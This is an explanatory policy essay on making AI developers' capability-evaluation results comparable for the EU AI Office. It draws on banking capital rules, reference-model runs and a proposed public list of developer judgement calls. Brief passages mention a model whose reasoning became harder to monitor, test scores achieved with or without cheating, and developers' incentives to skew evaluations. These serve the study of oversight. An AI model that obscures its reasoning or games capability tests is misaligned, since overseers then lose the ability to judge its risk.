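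An evaluation is suitable if it reveals enough about the risk. The researchers suggest judging this by how realistic it is, how well it detects changes in ability, how closely it relates to the risk and how rigorous it is. An evaluation is necessary if no equally informative one would cost the developer less or intrude less on its business. Balancing means deciding whether the information is worth the burden, given the model's likely risk and the developer's size.

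The paper compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws:

| Test | Burden | What the result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Low. It is self-contained and cheap to run | It shows the model the code that contains the flaw. Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of risk |
| BountyBench | Higher. Evaluators have to set up several systems | It resembles the work of security experts and shows at which stage a model fails |
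| CyberGym | Apparently the highest | It covers more, and more varied, flaws and gives the most statistically reliable results |

A regulator could start with the cheapest test and require a more demanding one only if the result is unclear or suggests a higher risk. If Larch 3 can't exploit a flaw even when given the relevant code, as in HonestCyberEval, it is very unlikely to find one in a large program by itself, so a more expensive test would add little.

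This argument counts against one fixed test for every model, but it allows a common sequence of tests. The AI Office could start all developers on the same first test and use the same results to decide which models move on to the second. Models that stopped at different stages wouldn't have comparable scores, but an official could see which ones got further.

Testing in sequence would probably save little for the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over UK AISI's hardest network, so it would almost certainly move on to the next stage after a simple screening test. Most of the savings would go to developers whose models are just above the compute threshold.

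Mougan and colleagues don't say which cyber test the Office should require, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for comparing how much information two evaluations provide. They want researchers who build evaluations to publish the costs as well as the results.

### What happened when banks measured their own risk

Banks have to hold capital (roughly, their owners' money) to absorb losses. The amount depends on their risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Under international rules from the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, large banks could use their own models to calculate many of the risk weights, with their supervisor's approval.

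Developers under the Code are in a similar position to banks. A bank needs less capital if its model produces low risk weights, just as Larch needs fewer safeguards if its own test puts Larch 3 in a low tier.

The results varied a lot between banks. *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (Basel Committee, 2013) found that most of the variation came from real differences in what the banks owned. To isolate the remaining variation, the Committee compared how 32 major international banks assessed the same borrowers. In a separate exercise on trading risk, the Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)*, 15 banks assessed a hypothetical portfolio.

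The 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed about how risky each one was. For some outliers, the difference could move the capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%, though the effect was smaller for most banks. For example, if a bank has €10 billion in capital and a typical model gives it €100 billion in risk-weighted assets, its ratio is 10%. A model that produced €83 billion would raise the ratio to 12%, and one that produced €125 billion would lower it to 8%.

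The same pattern in AI would be awkward for the Code. Developers might agree on which models are more capable but still put the same model in different risk tiers, and the tier determines the safeguards.

In December 2017 the Committee agreed on an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its risk-weighted assets. KPMG's *Basel Committee revised standards on the output floor* (2017) gives the rule, which amounts to:

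risk-weighted assets = the higher of (a) the bank's total using its approved methods and (b) 72.5% of its total under the standardised approach

Suppose a bank has €8 billion in capital. Its own models put its risk-weighted assets at €60 billion, and the standardised approach puts them at €100 billion. Without the floor, its capital ratio is 13.3%. The floor requires the bank to use €72.5 billion instead, which lowers the ratio to 11.0%. The Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* notes that using its own models can now lower a bank's risk-weighted assets by at most 27.5% compared with the standardised figure.

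Banks must also disclose their risk-weighted assets under the standardised approach, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2017). This requirement resembles the proposal that AI developers report two scores.

The AI Office could copy the floor too, by treating a model as at least as capable as its score under fixed conditions. It wouldn't need to allow a discount like the banks' 27.5%. A standardised risk weight is only an estimate and may well be too high for a particular bank. But if Larch 3 solves 48% of the tasks under fixed conditions without cheating, it is capable of that score even if it scores lower on Larch's own test.

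Uniform rules also had a drawback in banking. The European Banking Authority's *Results from the 2019 Benchmarking Exercise* found that, for loans such as mortgages and small-business lending, the risk weights from banks' own models followed actual default rates more closely than the standardised ones did. A regulator that kept only the standardised figure would therefore have lost useful information. This is a good reason to keep AI developers' own evaluations alongside a common test.

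The banking rules have also taken a long time to spread. By October 2025, 12 years after its studies of how banks' results differed, the Basel Committee (2025) reported that the output floor was in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions. In March 2026, the US Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) took a different approach, which would give the largest banks a single set of capital ratios. According to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*, those banks could no longer use their own models for credit and operational risk, but could keep using models for market risk without the output floor.

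In May, *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) said this left the EU with difficult decisions about its own output floor. By November, *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) was comparing how EU reform options would affect individual banks, including one that would make temporary relief from the floor permanent. A common AI test would probably face the same pressure for relief if developers in other countries didn't have to take it.

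### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Supervisors can check a bank's model against what happens later. If a bank expects 1% of its mortgages to default and 3% do, its model was wrong. Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack this way. Cyberattacks are more frequent, so they provide some evidence, but disasters on the scale the Code addresses would be too rare to calibrate a test.

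The banks' estimates differed most for lending to governments, and the Committee thought the scarcity of defaults might be one reason the banks differed. There is even less data on the Code's worst risks, so developers' estimates may differ by more than the banks' did.

Bank supervisors also have a common unit, because every loss is an amount of money. An AI regulator has no obvious way to add a hacking score to a virology score. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that financial markets operate within relatively well-defined limits, while AI systems are more opaque and interact in ways that are harder to predict. They also cite Palumbo's finding that financial regulators have had clearer mandates and indicators for systemic risk than the AI Act provides.

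In the 2013 exercise, all the banks assessed the same borrowers, so any disagreement came from the banks. If the AI Office gave every developer the same hacking tasks to run on its own model, the results would mix differences between models with differences in method. To isolate the method, the developers would all have to test the same model.

### Reference runs and other smaller steps

The AI Office could ask each developer to run its tests on the same openly available model and report that score next to its own model's. Suppose the open model solves 30% of Larch's 40 hacking tasks and 50% of the competitor's 60. The competitor's test then looks easier, so its model may not be better at hacking than Larch 3, even though it scored 70% and Larch 3 scored 55%.

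An official can compare the odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure:

| | Larch's test | Competitor's test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model | 55 ÷ 45 = 1.22 | 70 ÷ 30 = 2.33 |
| Open reference model | 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43 | 50 ÷ 50 = 1.00 |
| Own model relative to reference | 2.9 times | 2.3 times |

By this measure Larch 3 is slightly ahead, although its score is 15 points lower. With so few tasks, this slight lead is well within the margin of error, so the official shouldn't conclude that Larch 3 is more capable. But the 15-point gap is no longer good evidence that the competitor's model is more capable, either. The calculation also assumes that a stronger model multiplies the odds of success by about the same amount on easy and hard tasks, which may not be true.

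Reference runs have two other weaknesses. Larch 3 looks safer if the open reference model scores well, so Larch has a reason to put more effort into eliciting that model's capabilities than its own model's. The AI Office could limit this by running the open model itself, since anyone can download it. The method also fails on tests so hard that the open model solves none of the tasks, because its score then can't be used to compare the two companies' results.

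A common reporting format, such as the one GovAI proposes for uplift, would be easier to introduce than a common test. Officials could use it to see how two models' test methods differ, but not what either model would have scored under the other's method.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make judgement calls. Developers would have to say what they decided at each point and on what principles, but the Office wouldn't prescribe the answer. It could see which positions are common and which companies regularly differ from the rest, and then challenge their reasons. She would introduce the list in the next revision of the Code.

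One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes. She considers it defensible, but sees it as a choice between the risk of overestimating a model's abilities and the risk of missing them. OpenAI published scores with and without this adjustment, so readers could see its effect. Her other examples are harder to find in a table of results. OpenAI released the same model although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic didn't give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

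One entry on the list might be how a developer counts refusals and why. If Larch and its competitor reported different methods, an official would know that the difference may explain part of the gap between their scores, but not how much of it.

Martino Lena thinks expecting regulators to set fixed safety standards is too optimistic while the technology changes so fast. Her concern is fair for a standard that takes years to write, but less so for a hacking test whose tasks change every year. Her list would be most useful for decisions that can't be made by testing, such as how much loss of monitoring is acceptable.

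Of these smaller steps, reference runs would do the most to make scores comparable. They should be fairly cheap because the developers already have the tests. The Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce and could propose a first round for cyber evaluations there, without waiting for a new version of the Code.
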